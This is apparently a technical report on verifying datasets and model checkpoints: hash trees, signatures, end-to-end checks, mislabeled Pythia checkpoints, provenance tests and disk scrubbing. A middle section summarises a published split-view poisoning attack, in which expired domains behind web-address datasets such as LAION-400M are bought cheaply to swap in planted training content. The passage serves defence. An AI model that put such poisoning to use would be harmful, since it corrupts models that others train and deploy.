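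| | Original | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 41 | 41 |
| Attention | 17 | 17 |
| Feed-forward | 88 | 31 |
| Output | 05 | 05 |
| Embedding and attention combined | 42 | 42 |
| Feed-forward and output combined | 99 | 28 |
| Root | 19 | 22 |

The search for the damage starts at the roots, which differ, so something has changed. The combined values for the embedding and attention tensors match, so neither of those tensors has changed. The combined values for the feed-forward and output tensors differ, and comparing the two leaves below them shows that the feed-forward tensor is damaged.

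With 10 million units, the tree has about 24 levels, so finding one damaged unit takes fewer than 50 comparisons. A tree also lets someone check one unit without the full list. They recompute the root from the unit and the 24 neighbouring hashes on the way up, which total 768 bytes, and compare the result with a trusted root. Locating damage requires the saved tree, or a good copy from which to rebuild it, because the root alone can't show where the damage is.

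Ali and Cassioli (2026), in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity on Blockchain*, fit the tree to the structure of the file. For models they use safetensors, a common weight format whose files begin with a header listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. Their program hashes a tensor's bytes, puts the tensor's name, type and shape before that hash, and hashes the result to make the leaf. Renaming a tensor or changing its declared shape therefore also changes its leaf. For tables, every cell becomes a leaf that includes its column name and row number, and each column has its own tree.

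In their tests, this scheme identified the one changed tensor or cell every time. In a 1.94-megabyte model with 80 tensors, a conventional tree with one leaf per megabyte could only narrow the change to an average of 40.5 tensors. Building the new tree took 3 to 6 times as long for models and 4 to 30 times as long for tables. All the test files were smaller than 2 megabytes. A table of 8,000 cells took about a second, and at that rate a billion cells would take a day and a half, so hashing cell by cell looks impractical for a large corpus without much faster code. Row numbers also cause a problem, because when the researchers inserted one row into a 20-row table, the comparison flagged most of the rows after it.

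Ali and Cassioli concede that a signed flat list of hashes would have located single changes equally well. For a checkpoint with several hundred tensors, the flat list in the manifest is simpler and adds almost no overhead. Hash trees become useful with millions of units, or when many people each need to check a small part.

Anyone who builds such a tree should also record the number of units. If a level has an odd number of values, the usual fix, which Ali and Cassioli adopt, is to pair the last value with itself. The units A, B, C then produce the same root as A, B, C, C unless each leaf includes its unit's name or position.

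### Hashing bytes or hashing content

A hash of the stored bytes catches every change in a file, including harmless ones. A gzip file can store a timestamp, so compressing the same text twice can produce two files with different hashes. Splitting a model into eight files instead of four changes every file hash, even though the weights are the same.

The alternative is to decode the file first and hash what it contains, such as the text of each document or the values in each tensor. This hash stays the same if the file is recompressed or converted to another format. But an update to the decoder can change the hash of an undamaged file, and the hash misses damage in any part of the file that the decoder ignores. For example, the tensor leaves of Ali and Cassioli don't change if somebody reorders the tensors within the file, and as the paper describes them, they don't cover the free-text notes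 that a safetensors header may contain.

Small choices in decoding can also change the hash. For example, the letter é has two valid encodings in Unicode, which look identical but give different hashes. For weights, hashing the exact bits of each number is safest, since two programs may print the same number with different digits.

The byte hash should be the main record because it needs no interpretation. A content hash is worth adding where files will be converted, so that someone can confirm afterwards that the text or weights are unchanged.

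### Taking the hash early enough

A hash can detect only corruption that happens after the hash is computed. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) makes a more general argument about where checks belong. Its main example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk at either end may return wrong data, the software may make a mistake while copying between buffers, memory may fail, the network may lose or alter packets, and either machine may crash. Even if the network were perfect, the other faults could still occur, so the copying program would still need its own check.

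"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" recommends checking a file transfer from end to end. The receiving computer writes the file to its disk, reads it back, recomputes the checksum and sends it to the sender. The sender compares it with the original file's checksum, and if the two differ, the transfer starts over.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which people relied on checks at each step of a transfer instead of checking the files on arrival. The network used a checksum to protect each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined the local networks, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault and swapped about one pair of bytes for every million bytes it passed. Many source files of an operating system went through it repeatedly. Some became corrupt, and their owners had to repair them by hand from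 old printed listings. At that rate, a one-gigabyte shard of data or weights would arrive with about a thousand swapped pairs, even though every packet checksum was correct.

Checks on single steps still save time. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, the chance that a file of 1,000 packets arrives complete is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so resending the whole file after each failure would almost never succeed. Checking each packet lets the computer resend only the missing ones. Per-shard hashes save time in the same way when copying a large corpus.

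File systems with built-in checksums have a similar gap. Sun Microsystems' ZFS stores the checksum of each block in the block above it, so the whole disk forms a Merkle tree. In 2010, Zhang, Rajimwale and colleagues tested ZFS by flipping bits on the disk and in memory (*End-to-end Data Integrity for File Systems*). ZFS detected all the damage on the disk. It keeps two or three copies of its own bookkeeping data, so it could repair that, but by default it keeps only one copy of user files, so it could only report an error when those were damaged.

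ZFS can miss damage that happens in memory. When a program writes a file, ZFS holds the new data in memory for up to 30 seconds and computes the checksum only when it moves the data to disk. If a bit flips before then, ZFS computes the checksum from the corrupted data, so later checks don't detect the error. ZFS can also miss damage to data it has already read, because it checks a block when it comes off the disk, then keeps it in memory and returns it to programs without checking it again.

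To estimate how often this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran four simulated workloads 100 times each and flipped 16 random bits of memory in every run. If a share P₁₆ of the runs ended with corrupt data on disk, the probability for a single flip is

P₁ = 1 − (1 − P₁₆)^(1/16)

For a simulated file server, 44% of runs ended that way, or 3.6% per flip. For a mail server, none did. The chance that a program read corrupt data ranged from 0.6% to 7.1% per flip. The test machine had 2 gigabytes of memory without error correction. Servers used for training normally have error-correcting memory, which reduces the risk from each fault, but they also have far more memory. In the follow-up paper *Zettabyte Reliability with Flexible End-to-end Data Integrity*, Zhang, Myers and colleagues modified ZFS to extend protection along the whole path, including memory.

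A training program should hash a checkpoint's tensors before passing them to the file system. Example code by Spoczynski and Melara instead saves the checkpoint and then hashes the saved file, so if the data were damaged on the way to the file, the hash would match the damaged version. Hashing first takes little time if the work is split across cores. A 70-billion-parameter model and its optimizer state take up about a terabyte, which one core can hash with SHA-256 in 11 minutes, or 64 cores in about 10 seconds if each hashes one part.

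When a program reads back a recent file, the operating system may return it from a cache in memory without touching the disk. A read that bypasses this cache, or one from a different machine, tests what the drive actually stored.

Finally, if a program hashes a model file and then opens it again to load it, the contents can change in between. Spoczynski and Melara warn about this, yet their example loader hashes the file and then reopens it. Reading the file into memory once, then hashing and loading those same bytes, prevents this, although a later memory fault can still alter the weights.

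### Protecting the record with a signature

A hash stored beside its file protects only against accidental changes. Anyone who can replace the file can also replace the hash with a new one, and the check will pass. No hash function can prevent this, because computing the hash requires no secret.

One remedy is to keep the hashes where the attacker can't write, such as on a separate system that other people control. Another is a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. An attacker who changes a model can write a new manifest but can't sign it with the publisher's key. The person checking must get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, because otherwise the attacker could substitute their own. The public blockchain on which Ali and Cassioli record their roots has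 a similar limit. Anyone can register a root there, so a record proves only that some account registered it at a certain time, and the reader must learn from elsewhere which account belongs to the publisher.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains the OpenSSF Model Signing specification for recording what a model's files should contain. A publisher hashes each file, signs the list of hashes, and distributes the signature with the model. The publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that links signatures to an account, such as an email address, and records them in a public log. With Sigstore, the publisher doesn't have to protect a private key for years.

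Adoption seems limited. Nvidia began signing the models in its catalog in 2025, but Ali and Cassioli write in 2026 that people who exchange datasets and models almost always rely on a single SHA-256 hash of the whole file. Spoczynski and Melara write that most signing schemes assume one signer and require a complete new signature after every change, which is impractical because a model may pass through a developer, a company that adapts it and another that compresses it.

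A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed these exact files, not that the files were good. Fogel and colleagues say their checking program can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. It also can't detect an attacker who controls the publisher's build system or steals the key, or changes made to the weights in memory after the check. Even an honest publisher can validly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

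### Whether the cryptographic results of 2026 change this advice

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks found with Claude, neither of which affected systems in use. One weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The other improved on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, notes that the AES attack reaches 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and poses no threat to the full version. He considers it perhaps more significant that the model found nothing stronger. This is mildly reassuring for SHA-256 and BLAKE3, which also scramble data over many rounds, but it isn't a test of either.

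In a more serious announcement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly said that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

That is indirect evidence in favour of SHA-256, because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures out of hash functions and allows SHA-256 as one of them. SLH-DSA depends on nobody being able to find an input that produces a given hash. A manifest needs a very similar property: nobody can make a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. If SLH-DSA is safe, SHA-256 probably has that property too. The evidence is weaker for attackers who prepare both files, and it doesn't apply to BLAKE3, which isn't part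 of the standards. Still, none of these announcements lists either hash as affected, and they give no reason to replace them.

Signatures are a bigger worry. Many, including those that Sigstore normally produces, rely on elliptic curve mathematics. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the joint statement doesn't say whether this mathematics is affected. Both companies have moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward to the first half of 2027. Publishers who expect people to check a model years from now should plan to sign its manifest again with a post-quantum scheme. Keeping a dated copy of the manifest offline also helps, because an attacker who can forge signatures still can't alter a copy that someone else already holds.

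### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Some datasets consist only of web addresses with captions or labels, and each user downloads the images or documents separately. One example is LAION-400M, which lists addresses for about 400 million images. A manifest of such a dataset can be used to detect changes to the list, but not to the content at those addresses.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a "split-view" attack on datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. People who download the data later may get different content from what the list's compilers saw, because anyone can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 images.

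The remedy is to publish each item's address with a cryptographic hash of the item, computed when the compilers first downloaded it. Users then discard any download that doesn't match its hash. The hashes for 400 million images add about 13 gigabytes. CRC32C would be useless here because the attacker chooses the new content and could easily make its checksum match.

A strict hash check also rejects files that changed for harmless reasons, because the hash can't distinguish those changes from an attack. Websites shrink images, compress them again or add a watermark, and a text page may change at every visit because of an advertisement or a date. If 20% of the images had changed harmlessly and an attacker controlled 0.01%, the check would discard 80 million harmless images to exclude 40,000 planted ones, or 2,000 for each. The remaining data would also be skewed towards sites that rarely update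 their files.

A looser comparison would keep more of the data. Perceptual hashes give similar values for images that look alike, so they tolerate resizing and compression, but they also let an attacker alter an image slightly without triggering the check. For text, hashing only the main article avoids false alarms from advertisements, but the check then relies on the program that extracts the article. Distributing the content itself with an ordinary manifest avoids the problem altogether, but copyright is often why the compilers published only a list.

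## Checking that intact files are the right files

A block can pass its checksum and still hold the wrong data. After a lost write, the old data remains and still matches its old checksum. A misdirected write that replaces a whole block also replaces its checksum, so the overwritten block looks intact too. Similarly, a checkpoint file can match its hash and still contain weights from a different training step, dataset or model than its name suggests.

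### How storage systems record where a block belongs

T10 Protection Information, a common format for disks, adds eight bytes to each sector. Two hold a checksum, two are free for the storage system to use, and four usually hold the sector's address. If a drive writes data meant for address 5,000 to address 9,000, the next read of 9,000 returns data tagged 5,000, and the hardware reports an error. It reports no error on a read of 5,000, because the old data there have the right address and a valid checksum.

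NetApp's check of each block's file and position can miss an older version of the same data, so catching every lost write requires a record outside the block. ZFS stores each block's checksum in the block above it, so after a lost write the old data no longer match the checksum.

| What the system records | Misdirected write, at the address it overwrote | Lost write |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum beside the block | Missed if the write replaced the whole block | Missed |
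| Checksum and address beside the block | Caught | Missed |
| Checksum, file and position beside the block | Caught | Caught only if the old data belonged to another file or position |
| Checksum in the block above | Caught | Caught |

A checkpoint also needs an outside record, because its own manifest can match even when the files are out of date. Suppose a program saves a checkpoint every thousand steps into a folder called "latest", and the save at step 20,000 fails without an error. The folder still holds the checkpoint and manifest from step 19,000, so every hash matches. A separate log with the step and hash of each save would show that the files are old.

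### Damage to the records themselves

Records kept outside a file can be wrong too, including the file system's own records about its files, called metadata. An inode lists a file's size and the blocks that hold its content, a directory links names to inodes, and a map shows which blocks are free. One wrong number in an inode can put a piece of one file in the middle of another, and one wrong bit in the map can make the system overwrite a block that a file still uses.

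Programs called fsck, short for "file system check", look for such damage by comparing the records with one another. No two files should claim the same block, the map should mark every block in use as taken, and every name in a directory should lead to an existing inode. These comparisons need no stored hash, because the same facts appear in more than one place.

The fsck tool makes a file system's records agree with each other, but the records may still be wrong. When two files list the same block, the version for Linux's ext file systems can give each file its own copy, which makes the structure valid, but at least one file probably still contains wrong data. If a directory loses a file's name, fsck moves the file to a folder called lost+found and names it with a number, which preserves the content but not the original name. If lost writes leave an older but consistent set of records, fsck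 finds no errors.

File systems of the 2000s did little to catch such damage as it happened. In *IRON File Systems*, Prabhakaran, Bairavasundaram and colleagues (2005) put a software layer between the file system and the disk. The layer made chosen reads or writes fail, or returned altered blocks, and could target a particular structure such as an inode or a directory. The researchers tested ext3, ReiserFS and JFS on Linux and, in less detail, NTFS on Windows. Ext3 ignored many write errors, while ReiserFS often reacted to one by halting the whole machine. To detect corruption, the file systems relied mostly on plausibility checks, such as looking for a fixed number at the start of certain blocks. A well-formed block from the wrong place passes such a check. The researchers judged the file systems' reactions to faults often inconsistent and sometimes buggy, and built a version of ext3 with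 checksums, copies of the metadata and parity.

XFS now stores a checksum in each metadata block, along with the block's address and owner. It still has no checksums for the contents of ordinary files, such as a training corpus or model checkpoint.

Corpora and checkpoints have metadata of their own. A large checkpoint usually comes with an index that lists which shard holds each tensor, and a tokenized corpus has an index of where each document begins. By analogy with fsck, a program could check that:

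- every tensor in the index exists in the listed shard, and in no other;
- the tensors' shapes fit the model's configuration;
- document positions increase, and the last document ends where the data end;
- every checkpoint in the saving schedule exists.

None of these checks needs an earlier hash, so they also work on files published without a manifest. They can't detect a complete, well-formed checkpoint under the wrong name.

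### Copied checkpoints in the Pythia suite

The best-documented cases of published weights being the wrong files involve Pythia, a set of language models. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 so that researchers could study how models change during training. The original suite has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI meant to train each size twice, once on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated version of it. Each run has 154 published checkpoints, labeled by training step from 0 to 143,000. Studies of training depend on those labels because they plot their results against the step.

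In *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, the user yumpus listed at least eight steps of the 12B model and one of the 1B model with missing weight files. Checking the files against the saving schedule would have found these gaps before release.

Copies are harder to notice. In February 2026, Li, in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, compared the five generations of the 2.8B model that EleutherAI had published over the years, and found copied checkpoints in three of them:

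| Generation | Standard Pile | Deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|
| 1: pythia-2.7b | No problem found | No problem found |
| 2: pythia-2.8b-v0 | Same models as generation 1 | Same models as generation 1 |
| 3: neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every step is a copy of the final checkpoint of generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4: neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every step has the same weights, almost equal to the final deduplicated checkpoint | No problem found |
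| 5: pythia-2.8b | Single-file weights: same fault as generation 4. Sharded weights: each step is a copy of the deduplicated checkpoint for that step | No problem found |

"Almost equal" refers to cosine similarity, which treats all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. A value of 1 means exactly the same direction. The repeated weights in generation 4 had a similarity above 0.99 to the final deduplicated checkpoint. The standard and deduplicated models of generation 2, which come from separate training runs, had a similarity of only about 0.45.

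The two faults in generation 5 would mislead a researcher in different ways, depending on which files their software loads. The single-file weights would produce a flat graph of the model's progress, which looks suspicious, while the sharded weights would produce a believable curve that actually comes from the other training run.

Xun (2026) ran into the problem in *Lagged Coupling*, a study of six Pythia sizes at eight steps each. Xun's program hashed every weight file before use and required all the hashes within a series to differ. The 2.8B files failed this check, and Xun replaced them with an intact version before collecting results. Checking file sizes would have missed the fault, because every step of a model has the same number of weights, and so would testing whether the files load.

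Xun writes that generation 5's damaged safetensors and PyTorch files are byte-for-byte copies of each other. This can't be literally true, because the two formats arrange their contents differently. Li's account, that both files contain the same repeated weights, is more plausible.

Xun's rule takes little work and catches most of the faults in Li's table. It misses the sharded files in generation 5, because they differ from step to step. Finding those requires comparing hashes across series as well. Even that would miss a single near-copy like the weights in generation 4, because changing one bit changes the whole hash. A cosine similarity close to 1 between two supposedly separate runs would reveal the copy, but computing it requires reading both files in full.

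Equal hashes can also be legitimate. Generation 2 is generation 1 under a new name, and many publishers offer the final checkpoint both under its step number and as the default download. Training in 16-bit numbers sometimes skips the first few updates, which leaves the earliest checkpoints identical. A program that flags equal hashes therefore needs a list of permitted duplicates.

Comparing published hashes doesn't require downloading the weights. Hugging Face, the site that hosts Pythia, keeps a small pointer file listing each large file's SHA-256 hash and size. EleutherAI's pointer for one pythia-2.8b weight file gives a size of 5.68 gigabytes. Comparing pointers for 154 files of that size would avoid downloading about 875 gigabytes.

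A checkpoint's loss can also help show whether its step label is right. An untrained model guesses almost evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, so its loss should be near ln 50,000, or 10.8. A checkpoint labelled step 0 with a much lower loss can't be untrained. For later steps, one could run the checkpoint on the next training batch and compare its loss with the value in the training log. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a related comparison to join the logs of interrupted runs. The Pythia-1B log comes in three pieces, and the losses in their 49-step overlaps agree to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the pieces almost certainly record the same run. For the 410M model, the losses in the overlap differ by up to 0.019.

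EleutherAI has known about the 2.8B fault since at least early March 2026. Xun cites issue 195 on the project's GitHub page, dated 6 March, in which a user reported identical checkpoints from step 0 to step 6300. Pythia has no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the user may have meant 63,000. In a postscript, Li writes that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. A repair changes the weights stored under the same name, so papers that give only the name "pythia-2.8b" leave it unclear which weights they used.

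### A model trained on the wrong data

The files in the deduplicated 2.8B series are intact, but the model appears to have been trained on the standard Pile rather than the deduplicated version. No hash of the weights could show this, because the weights are exactly what the training run produced.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the problem while developing a test for whether one model derives from another. The test uses the order of a model's training text. Models retain recent text slightly better, because later training partly overwrites what they learned earlier. If the developer shuffled the data at random, a text's place in the order is unrelated to how predictable the text is, so a model that never trained in that order should show no link between a text's place and the likelihood it gives that text.

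Take n sequences x₁ to xₙ that the model saw at steps t₁ to tₙ. The test computes

ρ = rank correlation between log μ(xᵢ) − log μ₀(xᵢ) and tᵢ

where μ(xᵢ) is the likelihood from the model under test and μ₀(xᵢ) is the likelihood from a reference model that didn't train in this order. Subtracting the reference removes most of the difference between easy and hard texts, which cut the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values. It is 1 if both lists rise together, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

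Suppose five sequences appear in the order 1 to 5, with differences of −0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. Their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 5 and 4, which gives ρ = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 8 give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is 8/120 or about 7%. For large n, the test converts ρ into a p-value through

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

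which follows a known distribution if the model and the order are independent.

With many sequences, even a tiny correlation is conclusive. Kuditipudi and colleagues used up to a million sequences of 64 tokens for each dataset and usually found correlations between 0.001 and 0.1. As a control, they tested both 6.9B models against the training order of the deduplicated model. The deduplicated model showed a clear correlation, while the standard model showed almost none.

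A test based on training order found evidence that pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the standard Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. With a million sequences, a correlation of only about 0.016 would produce that p-value. Order distinguishes the standard and deduplicated versions of the Pile much better than content does, because they share most of their text but EleutherAI shuffled them separately. The p-value accounts only for chance and can't rule out a mistake in the test itself, such as a mix-up between the two order files, so a check by a different method is valuable.

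Li repeated part of the training to try to find out which version of the Pile the deduplicated 2.8B model was trained on. Starting from the model's published step 0 weights, Li trained on each version and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published ones. An exact match would have settled the question, but Li couldn't achieve one. EleutherAI had used 64 graphics processors, each handling one part of every batch. Li had 8 or 16, so each had to process several parts in turn and add up the results in a different order, which changes the rounding.

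In all five setups that Li tried with both datasets, the standard Pile came closer. The best setup ended at a distance of 2.36 with the standard data and 2.63 with the deduplicated data. In a control with the 70M deduplicated model, which nobody suspects of having the wrong data, the deduplicated data came closer, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps compared with 122 for the standard data. The suspect model was also closer to the standard run at all four steps where Li compared it with the two earlier 2.8B runs.

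Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive", and there are good reasons for the caution. Changing the hardware setup moved the distance from 2.36 to 3.75, far more than changing the dataset did. The 70M model also gave odd results when Li varied the form and order of the data. After 128 steps the distances were:

| Training data for the 70M deduplicated model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Deduplicated, preshuffled, with further shuffling | 3.89 |
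| Deduplicated, preshuffled, without further shuffling | 3.93 |
| Deduplicated, not preshuffled, shuffled during training | 5.14 |
| Standard Pile | 5.06 |

The two preshuffled runs came equally close even though they used different batches. Training on the right dataset in a different form gave as large a distance as training on the wrong dataset. Distance is therefore an imprecise measure of which data a model was trained on. But it's hard to see why errors of this kind would favour the standard data in every 2.8B comparison. Together with the training-order test, the retraining makes it very likely that the deduplicated label is wrong.

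If it is, the copied shards in generation 5 would hold a model trained on the standard Pile, as their name implies, even though that model comes from the deduplicated series.

Nobody seems to have published how the mix-up happened, but the file names would have made it easy. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a March 2025 copy of EleutherAI's instructions for repeating the training. They tell users to download the deduplicated data and assemble it in a folder called "pythia_pile_idxmaps", a name that doesn't mention deduplication. The instructions also include a SHA-256 hash for the assembled file. If the original training program had hashed the data it opened and saved the result with each checkpoint, anyone could check in seconds which data a checkpoint was trained on. The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, or about 414 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one processor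 core can hash that in about four minutes.

### Names that held the wrong variant

EleutherAI later added two smaller models, pythia-14m and pythia-31m, and listed both as standard. According to Pythia Paths, an unsigned web page that links to fixed versions of the files, both names held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026. EleutherAI then moved those models to names ending in "-deduped" and put standard models under the original names.

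The mistake affected research on randomness in training. For PolyPythias, researchers trained nine more models at each of five sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They included the original model as the tenth in each comparison. At 14M and 31M, the new models had seen the standard Pile and the original had seen the deduplicated one, so differences between the original and the new models could come partly from the data. Pythia Paths traced the original models' archived test results to versions now in the deduplicated history.

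Other studies probably used the same mixture. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (October 2025) appeared before the correction. It groups the main model with the nine extra seeds at both 14M and 31M, for ten models per size. The mixture probably had little effect on its conclusions, because it found similar behaviour across many models and datasets.

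Some model pages and copies remained out of date after the names were corrected. The page for EleutherAI's Pythia-14M-deduped still describes the model as having no version trained on the full Pile, although that version now exists as pythia-14m. A copy under another account, cosail-knu's pythia-14m, has the old name but is described as Pythia-14M-deduped. A hash would link such a copy to the right original whatever its name.

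Step numbers can mislead too. In the first release, EleutherAI trained three sizes with batches twice as large, then doubled the step labels so that equal labels meant equal amounts of text. For those sizes, a checkpoint labelled "step1000" comes from step 500. A manifest should therefore give both the step and the number of tokens seen. It should also record the seed for the initial weights separately from the seed for the data order, since EleutherAI has published 160M models that differ only in the seed for the initial weights.

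### Tokenizers, configuration and software

A model can have the right weights and still work badly because the small files stored with them are wrong. The tokenizer turns text into numbers, and each number selects a row of the embedding table. If a different tokenizer assigns the numbers differently, the model looks up the wrong rows. EleutherAI warns in its instructions that people who repeat the training sometimes end up with the wrong tokenizer, for reasons the group couldn't find. It suggests comparing two small files with the published ones and replacing them if they differ. Hashes in the manifest would automate that comparison.

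Chat models also need a template, which combines the messages of a conversation into one text and marks where each speaker begins. A chat model given another model's template usually still answers, but its answers may get worse because the markers aren't the ones it learned. The template is often stored in the tokenizer's configuration, so a manifest that covers only the weights leaves it out.

Missing settings cause trouble because software fills them in with defaults. Pythia Paths reports that the configurations of the two largest Pythia models omitted a value for the initial weights, so their training began from a different kind of initialization than that of the smaller models. This weakens comparisons between sizes. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026), a check of every model against a SHA-256 manifest had confirmed that the weights were intact. But the default way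 of computing attention returned an empty result instead of the attention values the researchers needed, so they had to choose another setting explicitly. Number formats can cause errors that are harder to notice than an empty result. The October 2025 study of behavioral phases ran all its models in 32-bit numbers because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in Pythia's training.

After a model is converted, it can be hard to confirm which weights it came from. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares a 16-bit model with a four-bit version. The researchers had hashes of the four-bit files but couldn't confirm that those files came from the same version of the weights as the 16-bit model, so they couldn't attribute the differences they found to the conversion alone. A record of the original weights' hash would have let them check.

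The software that loads a model can change while every file stays the same. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a Python library that checks for this. When somebody saves a model, the library records its SHA-256 hash, the Python version, the platform and the versions of a fixed list of packages. It also selects the packages that matter for that model. Before anyone loads the file again, the library compares the recorded hash and relevant versions with the current ones. The check has to happen first because files in some common model formats can run code as soon as a program opens them.

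In 14 tests, Modelstamp flagged changes to relevant packages and ignored changes to unrelated ones. Checking a one-gigabyte file took 3.3 seconds, about the speed of SHA-256 without special processor instructions. Dhekne designed the tests to match the library's rules, so they show that it works as specified but not how often a changed package harms a real model. A different version of a listed package may have no effect on the model, and a change to something outside the list may matter. Modelstamp also accepts an old model if its old manifest comes with it. A checksum can miss a lost write for the same reason.

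Comparing outputs would cover more of these cases at once. Whoever saves the model could also store a few inputs, as a user would enter them, along with the likelihoods the model gives. A later user would run the same inputs through the whole system and compare the likelihoods. A wrong tokenizer, template or setting would usually change them far more than rounding does. The comparison needs a tolerance for rounding, and it can miss faults that these inputs don't trigger.

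### Fields that would prevent each failure

*ASCENT* (2026) lists the exact published version of every model it uses. For most of them, it also lists the size and SHA-256 hash of each shard, and its programs recompute the hashes before loading and stop if one differs. For pythia-2.8b, the settings specify only the version, but the result files include the hashes of the shards that were loaded. Readers can use these hashes to confirm which weights the study used, but not to check whether the publisher labelled those weights correctly.

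That depends on who fills in the manifest and when. If a person types the dataset's name, or a script copies it from a configuration file, the manifest repeats any mistake in the name. The training program should instead record what it actually opened, computed and saved:

| Failure | Fields in the manifest | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A failed save leaves an old checkpoint in place | Step and hash of the latest save, in a log stored elsewhere | The newest checkpoint matches the log |
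| Checkpoints are missing | Full list of scheduled steps | Every listed file exists |
| Several steps hold the same weights | Step, tokens seen and a hash of the weights | All hashes in a series differ, apart from listed exceptions |
| One series holds another's checkpoints | Identifier of the training run | Hashes also differ between runs |
| The model trained on the wrong data | Hash of each data file the program opened, data order and seeds | The hashes match the manifest of the intended dataset |
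| The files behind a name change | Fixed version identifier and hash | Users cite and load that version |
| A converted model has an unknown origin | Hash of the original, and the conversion program with its version | The original's hash appears in its publisher's manifest |
| The tokenizer or chat template is wrong | Hash of each file | The hashes match before loading |
| A default replaces a missing setting | Complete configuration after the program has filled in the defaults | Related models differ only where intended |
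| The software or number format changes | Versions, number format, attention method and a few reference outputs | New outputs agree within a set tolerance |

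## Rereading stored files and repairing them

A manifest reveals damage only when a program compares the files with it. A program can check files in daily use whenever it opens them. An old checkpoint may go unread for a year, and people usually open it because something else has failed, such as the newest checkpoint or the disk with the other copy. If the old checkpoint is damaged too, they find out when no good copy is left.

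The standard defence is to scrub all stored data regularly. In the NetApp disk study by Bairavasundaram and colleagues, scrubbing found about 49% of the checksum mismatches on nearline disks and 73% of those on enterprise disks. Ordinary reads, partial writes and disk copying found most of the rest, but about 8% of the mismatches on nearline disks were found only during reconstruction, when the system was rebuilding lost data from the other disks in a group. With a single parity disk, rebuilding a block requires the matching block from every surviving disk, so if one of those is corrupt, the lost block can't be recovered. NetApp's systems scrubbed each group about every two weeks, and without scrubbing, the share of mismatches found during reconstruction would presumably have been higher.

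### How long damage waits

If a program rereads everything every T days, damage that appears at a random moment waits T/2 days on average and T days at most. Schwarz, Xin and colleagues, in *Disk Scrubbing in Large Archival Storage Systems*, derived the chance that a disk holds undiscovered damage at any given moment. If damage arrives at a constant rate of λ per day, the chance is

P = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

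which is close to λT/2 when damage is rare. Scrubbing at random times with the same average gap roughly doubles this, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one.

Take 10 petabytes on 1,000 disks. Rereading them in 14 days requires

10¹⁶ bytes / (14 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 8.3 gigabytes per second

That is 8.3 megabytes per second from each disk, or about 3% of what a hard disk can deliver, and four to six processor cores could compute SHA-256 at that speed. At the study's nearline rate of 0.466% a year, about 5 of the 1,000 disks would newly develop mismatches each year. Other schedules compare as follows:

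| Full pass every | Average wait | Reading speed for 10 PB | Disks with undiscovered mismatches at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 day | 58 GB/s | 0.01 |
| 14 days | 7 days | 8.3 GB/s | 0.09 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 3.9 GB/s | 0.19 |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.3 GB/s | 2.3 |

The last column uses the study's old disk rates, so it is only a rough guide.

The time between rereads matters most when a disk fails. Suppose a system has to rebuild that disk from seven others. If those seven are reread every two weeks, the chance that at least one holds undiscovered corruption is about 0.06%. If nobody has read them for three years, it is about 9%. Latent sector errors, which are far more common, raise both figures.

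### Choosing the order and the frequency

The simplest schedule reads each disk from start to end at a fixed pace. In *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing*, Oprea and Juels proposed a staggered order. They divide the disk into 128-megabyte regions and each region into 1-megabyte segments. The program reads the first segment of every region, then the second segment of every region, and so on. Latent sector errors tend to cluster, so sampling every region early often finds a cluster days before a start-to-end pass would. With segments of this size, the extra head movement slowed reading by only about 2%.

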